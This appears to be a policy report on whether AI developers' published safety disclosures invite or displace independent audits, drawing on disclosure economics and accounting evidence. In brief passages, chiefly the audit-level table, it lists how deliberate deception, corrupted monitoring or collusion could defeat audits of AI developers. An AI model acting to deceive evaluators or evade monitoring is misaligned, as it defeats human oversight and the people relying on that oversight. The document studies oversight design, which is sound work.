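# Do Voluntary AI Safety Disclosures Invite Independent Verification or Replace It?

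## Safety disclosures, independent verification and how one could affect the other

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish a good deal about the dangers of those models. These safety disclosures describe the tests the companies ran, the abilities they found, the safeguards they added and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Until recently, hardly any law required them. Most of the information comes from the company that sells the model, so customers, regulators and insurers have reason to want someone else to check it.

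Publishing safety test results could lead to more independent verification or less. When a company publishes a result, outsiders have a test they can try to repeat. But the result may also satisfy people who would otherwise have asked for an outside test, in which case the company's own report replaces independent verification.

### The documents

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of one Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In it, the company claims that Fable, the generally available version, has "additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anyone with an account can start testing that claim by asking Fable for help with such tasks. But "certain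 tasks" is vague, so if a safeguard failed, Anthropic could reply that the task was not one of those it meant.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, had not passed a threshold for autonomous action that the company calls ASL-4. Ordinary use of the model is a poor test of that conclusion because the evidence for it was internal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, saw the evidence because Anthropic chose to share it, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

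In a risk report, a developer uses evidence to argue that its models pose a stated level of risk. Developers may write one to comply with a framework, as Anthropic did with its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's general risk report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, and a new edition comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. These ratings have no units, so checking them means working through the argument behind them. Risk reports can also include information that reflects badly on the developer. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its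 bioweapon filters off* refers to an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic itself disclosed in the August report.

### From principles to evaluators inside the company

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose truth people can assess using evidence and argument. Evidence can only make most claims about an AI system more or less likely, and the paper acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all. It listed third-party auditing as one way to support verifiable claims. In such an audit, outsiders receive privileged access to private information and judge whether the developer's claims are accurate. There were no settled techniques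 for auditing AI systems at the time, and the paper recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits.

Safety frameworks began to appear in 2023. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of the four grades they define in *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR (2025) next planned to assess whole companies rather than individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. By October 2026, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, an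 arrangement known as embedded assessment.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, so publication alone is now weak evidence that these companies are willing to disclose. But the companies still choose much of the content. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that company policies partly cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the California and New York laws leave out. A legally required document is therefore still a safety disclosure, and a company's choices about what to include and how precisely to word it are still evidence about voluntary disclosure, though the effect of the legal requirement is a separate question.

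### Who tests, and what they test

Developers do much of the testing themselves, using staff who know the system best and have an interest in the result. For some outside testing, the developer hires a firm, sets the question and decides what happens to the results. The firm may have skills the developer lacks, but if it cannot publish unfavorable results, its work offers little more assurance than the developer's own statements. Independent verification here requires people who do not work for the developer and who can reach and publish an adverse conclusion. An invited review is one that the developer requests or agrees to, and its reviewers usually receive non-public information. An uninvited check uses public information or ordinary access to the model.

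An evaluator's independence depends on more than who funds it. Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, and the 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Donations fund METR, but it discloses that AI companies have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. Under the criteria Anthropic set out in October 2026, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

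A reviewer's power to publish is harder to judge from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers cannot see any reviews that were vetoed, so they should give somewhat less weight to a review published under such terms. METR had better terms for its November reviews. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

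An evaluator can check whether a developer's analysis holds up, or can start from a question and gather new evidence. METR published one assessment of each kind on 5 November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the danger from AI automating research was low. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An assessment of this second kind can cover matters the developer never raised, but its readers may have less to go on. In this case, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

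Checking an analysis also has a limit, because it tests the argument for a conclusion rather than the conclusion itself. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, but the risk may still have been very low.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside investigators should currently aim to confirm companies' claims. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that investigators would do better to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. If Cotra is right, counting confirmed and refuted claims would miss much of the most useful outside work. A new assessment therefore counts as independent verification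 here if it bears on a developer's claim.

### How much assurance a check can give

Independent checks vary widely in strength, and the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues offers the most developed scale. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously check what a developer claims about safety and security, and also judge how its systems and practices measure up to relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They argue that audits should assess the company as a whole, because an auditor could be right about a flagship product and still misjudge the risk if the company runs a less guarded model internally. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

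| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
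| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, safety records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
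| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The level expresses confidence in the conclusion, not how reassuring the conclusion is. An auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. The important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because at AAL-2 and below auditors look for errors and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

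### Trigger and substitute

A safety disclosure triggers verification if it leads to more checking than would have taken place had the company published nothing, and substitutes for verification if it leads to less. It also substitutes for verification if it reduces demand for checking, as when a regulator reads a risk report and drops a plan to request an audit, even if the request would not have led to one.

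Safety disclosures could plausibly either invite independent verification or replace it. Outsiders can test a company's published claims and criticize it by the standards it has accepted in its published policies. Brundage and colleagues made the second point in 2020 about codes of ethics, which they otherwise thought far too weak. But a long, technical document may persuade readers that competent people are already handling safety, and a vague one may contain no claims specific enough for willing testers to check.

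Disclosure can also change what evaluators check without changing how much they check. The 2026 paper warns that it is easy for auditors to examine what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. Ten evaluators might all rerun the published tests of a released model, which is real verification, while no one examines the unreleased one. A simple comparison of V₁ with V₀ would not show this.

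### Why a correlation misleads

Nobody ever observes both V₁ and V₀ for the same disclosure. The tempting shortcut is to compare models that come with long safety reports with models that do not, and see which receive more outside testing. That comparison mixes two quantities:

observed difference = effect of disclosure on the models that had one + difference in checking that would have existed anyway

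In a hypothetical case, a leading model would attract ten outside tests if its developer published nothing, and a minor model would attract two. The leading developer publishes a long system card, and three of the ten would-be testers decide that their tests are unnecessary. The minor developer publishes nothing. An observer sees seven tests of the leading model and two of the minor one, and concludes that the system card attracted five extra tests. The card actually reduced the number of tests by three, while the gap in capability added eight.

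The worry is realistic because capability drives both disclosure and independent verification. Anthropic writes that more powerful models have required "more challenging risk assessments", and gives this as background to its use of outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues reason that anyone who thinks risk closely follows capability should want particular scrutiny of the most capable systems.

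Outside review can also lead to fuller disclosure. During its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about differences between its models, and Anthropic added further detail to the public version. A researcher who found longer reports alongside more outside review could easily conclude, wrongly, that the disclosure had prompted the review. Random assignment deals with both problems, and a change imposed from outside, such as a new law, can sometimes help.

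### What studies count

Even a sound comparison needs an outcome to measure. Studies use at least four, and the same disclosure can raise one while lowering another. For example, a detailed system card might prompt dozens of small tests by ordinary users but also convince legislators that evaluators don't need deeper access.

Demand for checks is the easiest effect to observe but the furthest from an actual check. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for security incidents and reported three, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent a follow-up letter asking which models and what period the review had covered, and whether there were any other incidents. The figures Anthropic disclosed made these questions more specific, though the incidents might well have prompted a letter anyway.

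Counting the checks carried out measures verification more directly, but it treats reviews with different levels of access as equal. Jurkovic and colleagues gave the August 2026 risk report a light review based only on the internal report, while METR also had extensive non-public data for its review. A count scores each review as one, so some studies measure depth of access.

The last outcome is what the developer changes after an adverse finding. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's sabotage report, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues by then. The drop doesn't equal the number of issues Anthropic fixed, because some issues in the published list were new and Anthropic had also addressed others that METR raised only in conversation or correspondence.

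## Economic models of disclosure and checking

Economists have long studied sellers who know more about a product than their buyers do. They model what a self-interested firm would publish and what a careful reader would conclude from it. These models are not about AI, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. But they help explain why a published claim could encourage outside checks in one setting and end them in another.

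### Unravelling

Suppose the quality of a firm's product is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the firm knows it. The firm can prove its quality at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and buyers pay whatever they expect the product to be worth. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average. Every firm with quality above 50 would then do better by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, buyers know that a silent firm's quality is between 0 and 50, so they pay it 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now have a reason to disclose, which pushes the price of a silent firm's product down to 12.5, and so on.

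Suppose firms below some quality t stay silent, and buyers pay a silent firm t/2. A firm exactly at t earns t by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so it prefers to disclose unless t is zero. Every firm above the lowest possible quality therefore discloses, a result economists call unravelling.

The result holds even without competition. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a monopolist who sells boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They need no past experience with the seller. This matters for AI because only a few companies sell the most capable models, and outsiders have little experience with each new model.

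In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any piece of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that any data the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than reveal everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

In practice disclosure has costs, such as staff time, lost trade secrets or, for some AI findings, the danger of publishing hazardous details. Robert Verrecchia analysed a model with such a cost in 1983. In the market above, suppose that disclosure costs 10. A firm at the cutoff now keeps t − 10 if it discloses and still earns t/2 if it does not:

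t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Firms below 20 stay silent, and buyers pay them 10, the average for that group. A firm with quality 15 could prove that it is better than the average silent firm, but it would keep only 5 after paying 10 for the proof. The cutoff is twice the cost of disclosure, so no firm would disclose at a cost of 50 or more. Silence is still a sign of low quality when disclosure is costly, but buyers can no longer tell a firm at 19 from a firm at 1.

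### The model assumes that someone can check

Unravelling requires that readers can verify the firm's claims, know that the firm has the information, and are sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people are that sceptical. The first condition matters most here, because assuming that readers can verify claims skips much of what this report is trying to find out.

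Grossman considered only statements that anyone can verify for free, such as the number of oranges in a box, and chose not to model the buyer's decision about whether to verify. Milgrom conceded that verification in the persuasion model takes "an extreme form", since the buyer can confirm even the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Milgrom also asked when a buyer should rely on a salesman and when the buyer should pay to investigate, but the model cannot be used to answer that question because its buyer has no option to investigate.

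Unravelling depends on the possibility of verification, because disclosure is informative only if someone could expose a false claim. It is therefore not evidence that disclosure leads to independent verification. Little actual checking may be needed. A seller who knows that buyers can count the oranges in a box will label it correctly, and buyers may then stop counting. Few checks could mean that the threat of checking works well or that nobody is able to check, and a study that only counts checks cannot distinguish the two.

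Some claims are too vague to verify even when checking costs little. Grossman mentioned a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot easily test this, mainly because the doctor has not said what "best" means. A developer's statement that its safeguards are strong is vague in the same way. Strictly, such a claim should count as silence in the model, and sceptical readers should think no better of a developer for making it.

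Unravelling can also fail when readers cannot absorb everything a developer could disclose. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. If a developer ran 20 tests and its readers could absorb five, it would report the best five. Sceptical readers would correctly assume that each of the other 15 results was no better than the worst one reported, but they would not learn what those results were. A very long risk report may avoid this problem for a reviewer with months to spend on it, but most readers will see only the summary, which the developer also writes.

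### When readers cannot check at all

If a firm can say anything and no one can check, its claims are what economists call cheap talk. In the market with qualities from 0 to 100, every firm would claim 100, buyers would ignore the claims, and all firms would sell for 50. Claims can still carry some information when the firm and the reader want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the better-informed party will then in effect report only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

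A numerical example shows why ranges can be credible when exact figures are not. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants to match its rules to the true figure. The developer wants the rules to match a figure 10 points higher than the true one. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add 10 to every one. Now suppose the developer says only whether the model is above or below 30, and the regulator acts on the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65. A developer whose model is exactly at 30 would like the regulator to act on 40, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it gains nothing by choosing one range over the other. Developers below 30 prefer to be treated as 15, and those above prefer 65, so all of them report the true range.

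With a bias of 10, the developer can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. With a bias of 2, it can distinguish up to five, and with a bias of 25 or more, it cannot credibly communicate anything. The closer the developer's interests are to the regulator's, the more precise its unverifiable claims can be.

Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" risk look like ranges of this kind. This is weak evidence of bias, because an honest company that could not measure the risk more precisely might use the same words. Anthropic also raised its rating in August 2026, so it does not always choose the most flattering range.

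According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical studies of direct communication assume either that people can withhold information but not lie or that they can say anything. Safety disclosures fall between the two. A developer could publish a false result, but it would run legal and commercial risks that depend on how likely someone is to find out. Independent verification would bring the developer's position closer to that of Grossman's seller of oranges, who can withhold information but not lie.

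### When readers do not know what the firm knows

A firm may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

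Return to the market with free, verifiable disclosure, and suppose that only a fraction p of firms have tested their products. The others stay silent because they have no results, and they cannot prove that they have none. A tested firm will hide its result if it is worse than the price that buyers pay for a silent firm's product. That price is an average over untested firms, whose expected quality is 50, and tested firms below the cutoff. The cutoff t solves:

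(1 − p)(50 − t) = p × t²/200

If half the firms have tested, firms with results below about 41 stay silent. The cutoff falls to about 24 if 90% have tested and to about 9 if 99% have. A little doubt about whether a firm has results therefore lets firms withhold quite a lot of bad news.

This fits AI developers well. If a system card doesn't cover a particular danger, readers often can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or disliked the result. Rep. Casar's office had to ask Anthropic about similar gaps in the company's report on security incidents. Evaluators with access to a company's records could settle such questions. A rule requiring every developer to run a specific test could also settle them, because readers would then know that a developer who reported no result still had one.

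The same doubt gives developers a reason not to run some tests. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) modifies the cheap-talk model so that the sender must first acquire the information, usually at a cost. A sender who would withhold a finding has little reason to acquire it. If a developer skips a test for this reason, there is no hidden bad result for an auditor to find, and the auditor could confirm that the developer reported every test accurately but still miss the danger. Independent verification would have to cover the choice of tests as well as their results.

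### How disclosure can displace investigation

The models so far concern what a firm will disclose. Researchers studying financial markets have also examined how disclosure affects investors' own research, which is closer to the question of whether disclosure invites verification or replaces it. In a 1985 model by Douglas Diamond, traders can pay to acquire private information about a firm, and the firm can commit to releasing information publicly. The release makes shareholders better off, partly because many traders no longer spend money finding out much the same thing.

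Information is usually worth less to people who already have some. Suppose that an investor's uncertainty about a firm, measured as a variance, is 1, and that either a public report or a private investigation of the same quality would halve it on its own. Without the report, investigating reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5. If the investor reads the report first, investigating reduces it only from 0.5 to 0.33. The investigation then removes a third as much variance but costs the same, so some investors will stop investigating.

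Public disclosure can displace investors' own research, an effect that Itay Goldstein and Liyan Yang call the crowding out of private information in a 2017 survey of disclosure in financial markets. They found that the overall effect on a market depends on how investors acquire information. A public report is more likely to displace research when it covers what investors would have looked for on their own. If it covers something else, or raises a question they had not thought to ask, it could make their own research more valuable.

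Diamond's result does not fully apply to AI safety, because the model assumes that the firm's announcement is genuine information. If the announcement could be selective or wrong, private research would do more than duplicate it. Investors can profit by trading on what they learn about a company, but someone who finds a flaw in a safety claim usually has no comparable way to profit. There may therefore be too little private investigation of AI safety even before any disclosure displaces it.

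Outside information can in turn affect what firms disclose. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that it discourages disclosure when disclosing is costly and encourages it when concealing is costly. The theorem says roughly that when two people disagree, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A firm with good news therefore expects outside evidence to improve readers' opinions anyway, so it has less reason to disclose if doing so is costly. This can leave readers worse off even though the outside information is better. A firm with bad news expects outside evidence to bring readers closer to the truth, so it has less to gain from costly concealment.

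Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, likewise found that public information can lead a manager to disclose more, contrary to the common intuition. For AI developers, this work suggests that plentiful outside testing would not always produce fuller system cards, but is more likely to where hiding a result is risky, for example because staff might report it or a law punishes omissions.

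### One reader's decision

Two disclosures that reduce a reader's doubts equally can have opposite effects on checking, as an example with invented numbers shows. An insurer is deciding whether to check a developer's claim that a safeguard works. Let q be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss from relying on it if it is false, and c the cost of checking. If a check always reveals the truth in time to avoid the loss, checking avoids an average loss of q × L, so the insurer checks when q × L exceeds c.

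| What the developer publishes | q | L | c | q × L | Does the insurer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | 0.10 | 100 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| A vague assurance that the insurer believes | 0.05 | 100 | 8 | 5 | No |
| A vague assurance that the insurer ignores | 0.10 | 100 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| A specific claim, with a test that is cheap to repeat | 0.05 | 100 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| A specific claim, with a test that is still expensive | 0.05 | 100 | 6 | 5 | No |

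The assurance, if believed, halves the insurer's doubt, and so does each of the specific claims. In this example, the insurer still checks only if the developer also brings the cost of checking below 5. Specific claims help lower that cost because the insurer can see from them what to test and which result would refute the claim. But a specific claim about a test that only the developer can run may discourage checking as much as a vague one.

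A disclosure can also raise q. If the developer reported that the safeguard had failed for several months, the insurer might put the chance of another problem at 0.20, and checking would be worthwhile at any cost below 20. Candid reports of failure may therefore attract more checks than reassuring ones, which gives a developer that dislikes scrutiny a reason to be less candid.

Stopping checks can be the right decision. If the vague assurance is well founded and the true chance of a false claim is 0.05, the insurer would waste money by spending 8 to avoid an expected loss of 5. If the assurance is empty and the true chance is still 0.10, the insurer accepts an expected loss of 10 to save 8. A fall in checking is harmful only if readers believe more than the evidence warrants, or if their own losses are smaller than the total harm at stake.

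When many people rely on the same AI safety claim, it may go unchecked even if checking would benefit them as a group. Suppose that 20 customers would each lose $10 if a claim were false, there is a 10% chance that it is false, and checking it costs $8. Checking would save each customer only $1 on average, so none of them would check, even though sharing the result of one check would save them $20 in total. This is the case for paying evaluators to check on everyone's behalf and publish what they find.

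The example also treats q, the share of false claims, as fixed, although a developer that expects no checks has less reason to be accurate. Suppose instead that the developer chooses how often to make false claims and readers choose how often to check. In equilibrium, each does so only some of the time. Readers check some claims and not others only if q × L equals c, so q settles at c/L. If the cost of checking falls from 8 to 3, the share of false claims falls from 8% to 3%. The rate of checking need not change, because it depends on what the developer gains from a false claim and loses if someone exposes it. Cheaper checks may therefore make disclosures more honest without increasing the number of checks.

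### When the threat of an audit silences firms

The threat of a check can affect whether a firm publishes anything at all. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a firm that can greenwash, which the paper defines as publicising environmental successes and hiding failures. The firm has two activities, each with probability r of success. Before the firm reports, its manager learns the outcome of each activity with probability θ. The manager can withhold outcomes but cannot lie about them.

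An activist investigates whenever the firm reports one success and says nothing about the other activity. If the activist finds a hidden failure, the activist penalizes the firm. Firms are not penalized for failing or for saying nothing about either activity. A firm that knows it has one success and one failure can therefore report both, report only the success and risk the penalty, or stay silent.

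With no threat of an audit, such a firm reports only the success. As the expected penalty rises, greenwash becomes less common and eventually disappears, but not all firms replace it with full disclosure. When the expected penalty equals or exceeds the most a firm could gain from greenwash, the firm discloses both outcomes if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and stays silent if r is above it.

Suppose a success adds 100 to a firm's value and a failure adds nothing. One firm has an 80% chance of success in each of two activities, but its manager learns only half of the outcomes. Its chance of success is above the threshold of 0.67, so it stays silent. Investors who hear nothing think it probably has no news and value the two activities at about 127. Reporting one success and one failure would lower that value to 100. A second firm has a 50% chance of success in each activity, and its manager learns 90%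 of the outcomes. Its chance of success is below its threshold of 0.91, so it discloses everything. Investors would take its silence as a sign of hidden failure and value the activities at less than 20.

The threat therefore produces the most disclosure from firms that outsiders already distrust and believe to be well informed. Firms with good reputations and poor internal information "clam up", as Lyon and Maxwell put it. In their model, a firm also has no incentive to install a better system for monitoring its environmental effects, because having one would make investors more suspicious of its silence. They suggest that this could justify policies that encourage firms to adopt such systems, since the systems would make audits more effective.

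An AI developer that has a reputation for caution but does little testing of its own is in much the same position as the first firm. If critics examine every system card for omissions but ignore developers that publish none, such a developer might decide to publish less. Some developers have released AI models without reports, though the economic model alone cannot establish that they did so to avoid criticism. The economic model implies that outsiders should scrutinise silence as well as selective disclosure. Where the law requires a report, a developer cannot stay completely silent, but it could still make only vague claims.

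Lyon and Maxwell assumed that partial disclosure triggers an investigation, because they gave the activist a fixed rule rather than goals and a budget. Their result is therefore about how the prospect of checking affects disclosure. Whether real activists or evaluators investigate after partial disclosure is an empirical question.

### Who pays for the check

How much a check reveals also depends on who orders it. In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) compared a market in which sellers pay an independent certifier with one in which buyers do. If sellers can buy certificates, buyers learn something even about a product without one, because they infer that its seller expected a poor result. If buyers order the checks, they learn nothing about a product they choose not to check.

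Suppose a good product is worth 100 to buyers and a bad one 20, a quarter of sellers have good products, and a good product costs 50 to make and a bad one nothing. Their formulas then imply that when sellers pay for certification, all those with good products buy certificates and the others do not. Certifiers therefore examine only a quarter of the products, but buyers know the quality of every one.

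When buyers pay, the certifier charges 20 for a check. Sellers of good products ask for 60, and a third of the sellers with bad products ask for the same price in the hope that nobody will check. Half the products offered at 60 are therefore bad. A buyer who skips the check has a 50% chance of overpaying by 40, so the expected loss (q × L) is 20, the same as the fee (c). Buyers check two thirds of these products, or a third of all products on the market, and they still pay 60 for a bad product one time in twelve. More products are checked than when sellers pay, but buyers know less about what they are buying.

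A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from their uncertainty. In this example, it earns the most by setting a fee at which buyers think a high-priced product is as likely to be bad as good. An evaluator that depended on fees from worried customers could similarly benefit from keeping them worried.

These results favour having the seller pay, but they assume that certifiers are honest. Stahl and Strausz regard capture, in which a seller influences the certifier's verdict, as a primary concern for certification, but leave it out of their model because it depends on the details of each market. Credit rating agencies originally charged investors but switched to charging bond issuers in the 1970s. After the 2008 financial crisis, many critics wanted to reverse this change because they feared capture. Stahl and Strausz think the reversal would make sense only if capture is significantly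 worse when issuers pay.

Having buyers pay for checks can also work better than having sellers pay if someone subsidises the checks. When buyers pay far less than a check costs, they can deter bad sellers by checking only some products, and society spends less on checks than if every good seller bought a certificate. Stahl and Strausz apply this argument to consumer organisations such as Which? in the UK and Stiftung Warentest in Germany, non-profits that sell test results to the public. METR, which runs on donations, resembles these organisations in its funding. But it cannot buy an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's agreement to test one, as a certifier hired by the seller would.

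Invited reviews of AI developers also lack a feature that makes certification by sellers informative. Buyers can draw conclusions from a missing certificate only if a seller with a good product could easily have obtained one. If evaluators have too few staff to review every developer, a careful company may have no review to show. A developer that can veto publication could then suppress an adverse review, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a developer that was never reviewed. Managers in Dye's model can withhold bad news for the same reason, because outsiders can't tell them from managers who have no news.

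Regulators also face a choice between a demanding test and a widely used one. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) found that a profit-maximising certifier designs certification so that only some sellers become informed, and the market learns only part of what they know. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and buyers could infer more from a refusal. This partly supports the recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit. The support is limited because a deceptive company can defeat such an audit, which is a different problem from imprecision in a test of product quality.

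### Where AI developers differ from the firms in the models

AI developers resemble the firms in these models because they know more than their readers, gain from looking safe, and can withhold information more easily than they can invent it. Unlike Grossman's seller, they publish repeatedly. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. A developer that expects to publish another report in a few months has more to lose by misleading its readers than a one-time seller does.

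The models fit less well when readers disagree about which results are favourable, because unravelling requires them to agree. If a developer reports that its model can find serious flaws in software, a regulator may see a danger while a customer sees a capable product. The developer might be eager to publish that result even though it is bad news about safety, so disclosing dangerous abilities does not necessarily show candour. Disclosing that a safeguard failed is a better test, because that result is unlikely to appeal to any customer.

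The models also assume that a firm loses money by staying silent, because buyers bear the consequences of poor quality and pay less when they suspect it. But much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who never bought it, and a customer might pay full price for a capable model with weak safeguards against misuse by others. If customers do not penalize silence, unravelling can occur only if regulators, insurers, investors or employees do.

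Grossman suggested that when quality is too expensive for buyers to verify, a seller can instead offer a warranty against an observable event, such as a car breaking down. A buyer with a full warranty no longer needs to know how good the car is. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate people for particular harms. That might work for a leak of customer data, but after a catastrophe the company could pay no more than its remaining assets and insurance would cover, so people would still need to know how likely a catastrophe was.

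## Records from accounting and environmental regulation

Listed companies have published audited accounts for decades, and US environmental agencies have long recorded which sites they inspected and what they found. Researchers can compare thousands of disclosures with the checks made before and after them. Most of these disclosures were voluntary, so simple comparisons can mislead, as they can with AI developers.

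In accounting, firms with better audits tend to voluntarily disclose more, and in more detail. But in environmental regulation, inspectors tend to visit firms less often after the firms report their own violations or pledge to pollute less.

### Earnings forecasts and audits

Many managers voluntarily publish forecasts of their company's earnings. No auditor can confirm a forecast when it comes out, but investors can later compare it with the company's audited accounts. According to the confirmation hypothesis, managers forecast more truthfully because they expect this comparison, and without it investors would have little reason to believe the forecasts.

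Audit quality matters because managers have some influence over the earnings they report. Suppose a manager forecasts $2.00 a share and the company earns $1.50. If the auditor is strict, the company reports about $1.50 and investors learn that the forecast was wrong. If the auditor lets the company count some of next year's sales early and report $2.00, the forecast looks accurate, and the manager has little reason to forecast more carefully next time.

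Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, used data on audit fees to test whether firms that buy more verification also disclose more voluntarily. They assumed that a firm paying unusually high fees was buying more verification. Such firms issued forecasts more often, their forecasts were more specific, timely and accurate, and investors reacted more strongly to them. The researchers concluded that audits and voluntary disclosure are complements, and their additional tests suggest that fear of lawsuits does not explain the link.

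However, audit fees are a rough measure of verification. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (Moon, Shipman and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier research found mixed evidence on whether higher fees buy better audits. Firms also choose both their auditors and their forecasts. A company that needs to raise money might both pay for a thorough audit and publish more forecasts to reassure investors. Ball and his co-authors used a statistical model of fees to allow for this, but it is hard to isolate the part of a fee that is unrelated to the firm's other choices.

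The collapse of Arthur Andersen offers better evidence of causation. Andersen was one of the largest US accounting firms until 2002, when it failed after the Enron scandal and its clients had to find new auditors. In *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, Frankel, Kalay and colleagues (2017) measured how these clients' forecasts changed from the year before the switch to the year after, compared with the change at other firms over roughly the same period. Relative to those firms, former Andersen clients increased their number of forecasts by 13% of the sample average. They also gave narrower ranges, and share prices responded more to their forecasts. The number of forecasts rose among older companies, which tend to have kept the same auditor for longer, but did not change significantly among younger ones.

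The working paper also reports a 14% rise in precision, but this partly repeats the first result. Its precision scale gives 4 points for an exact forecast, 3 for a range and 0 for no forecast. A firm that starts issuing ranges therefore gains 3 points even though none of its forecasts has become more precise. The narrower ranges are better evidence that forecasts became more specific.

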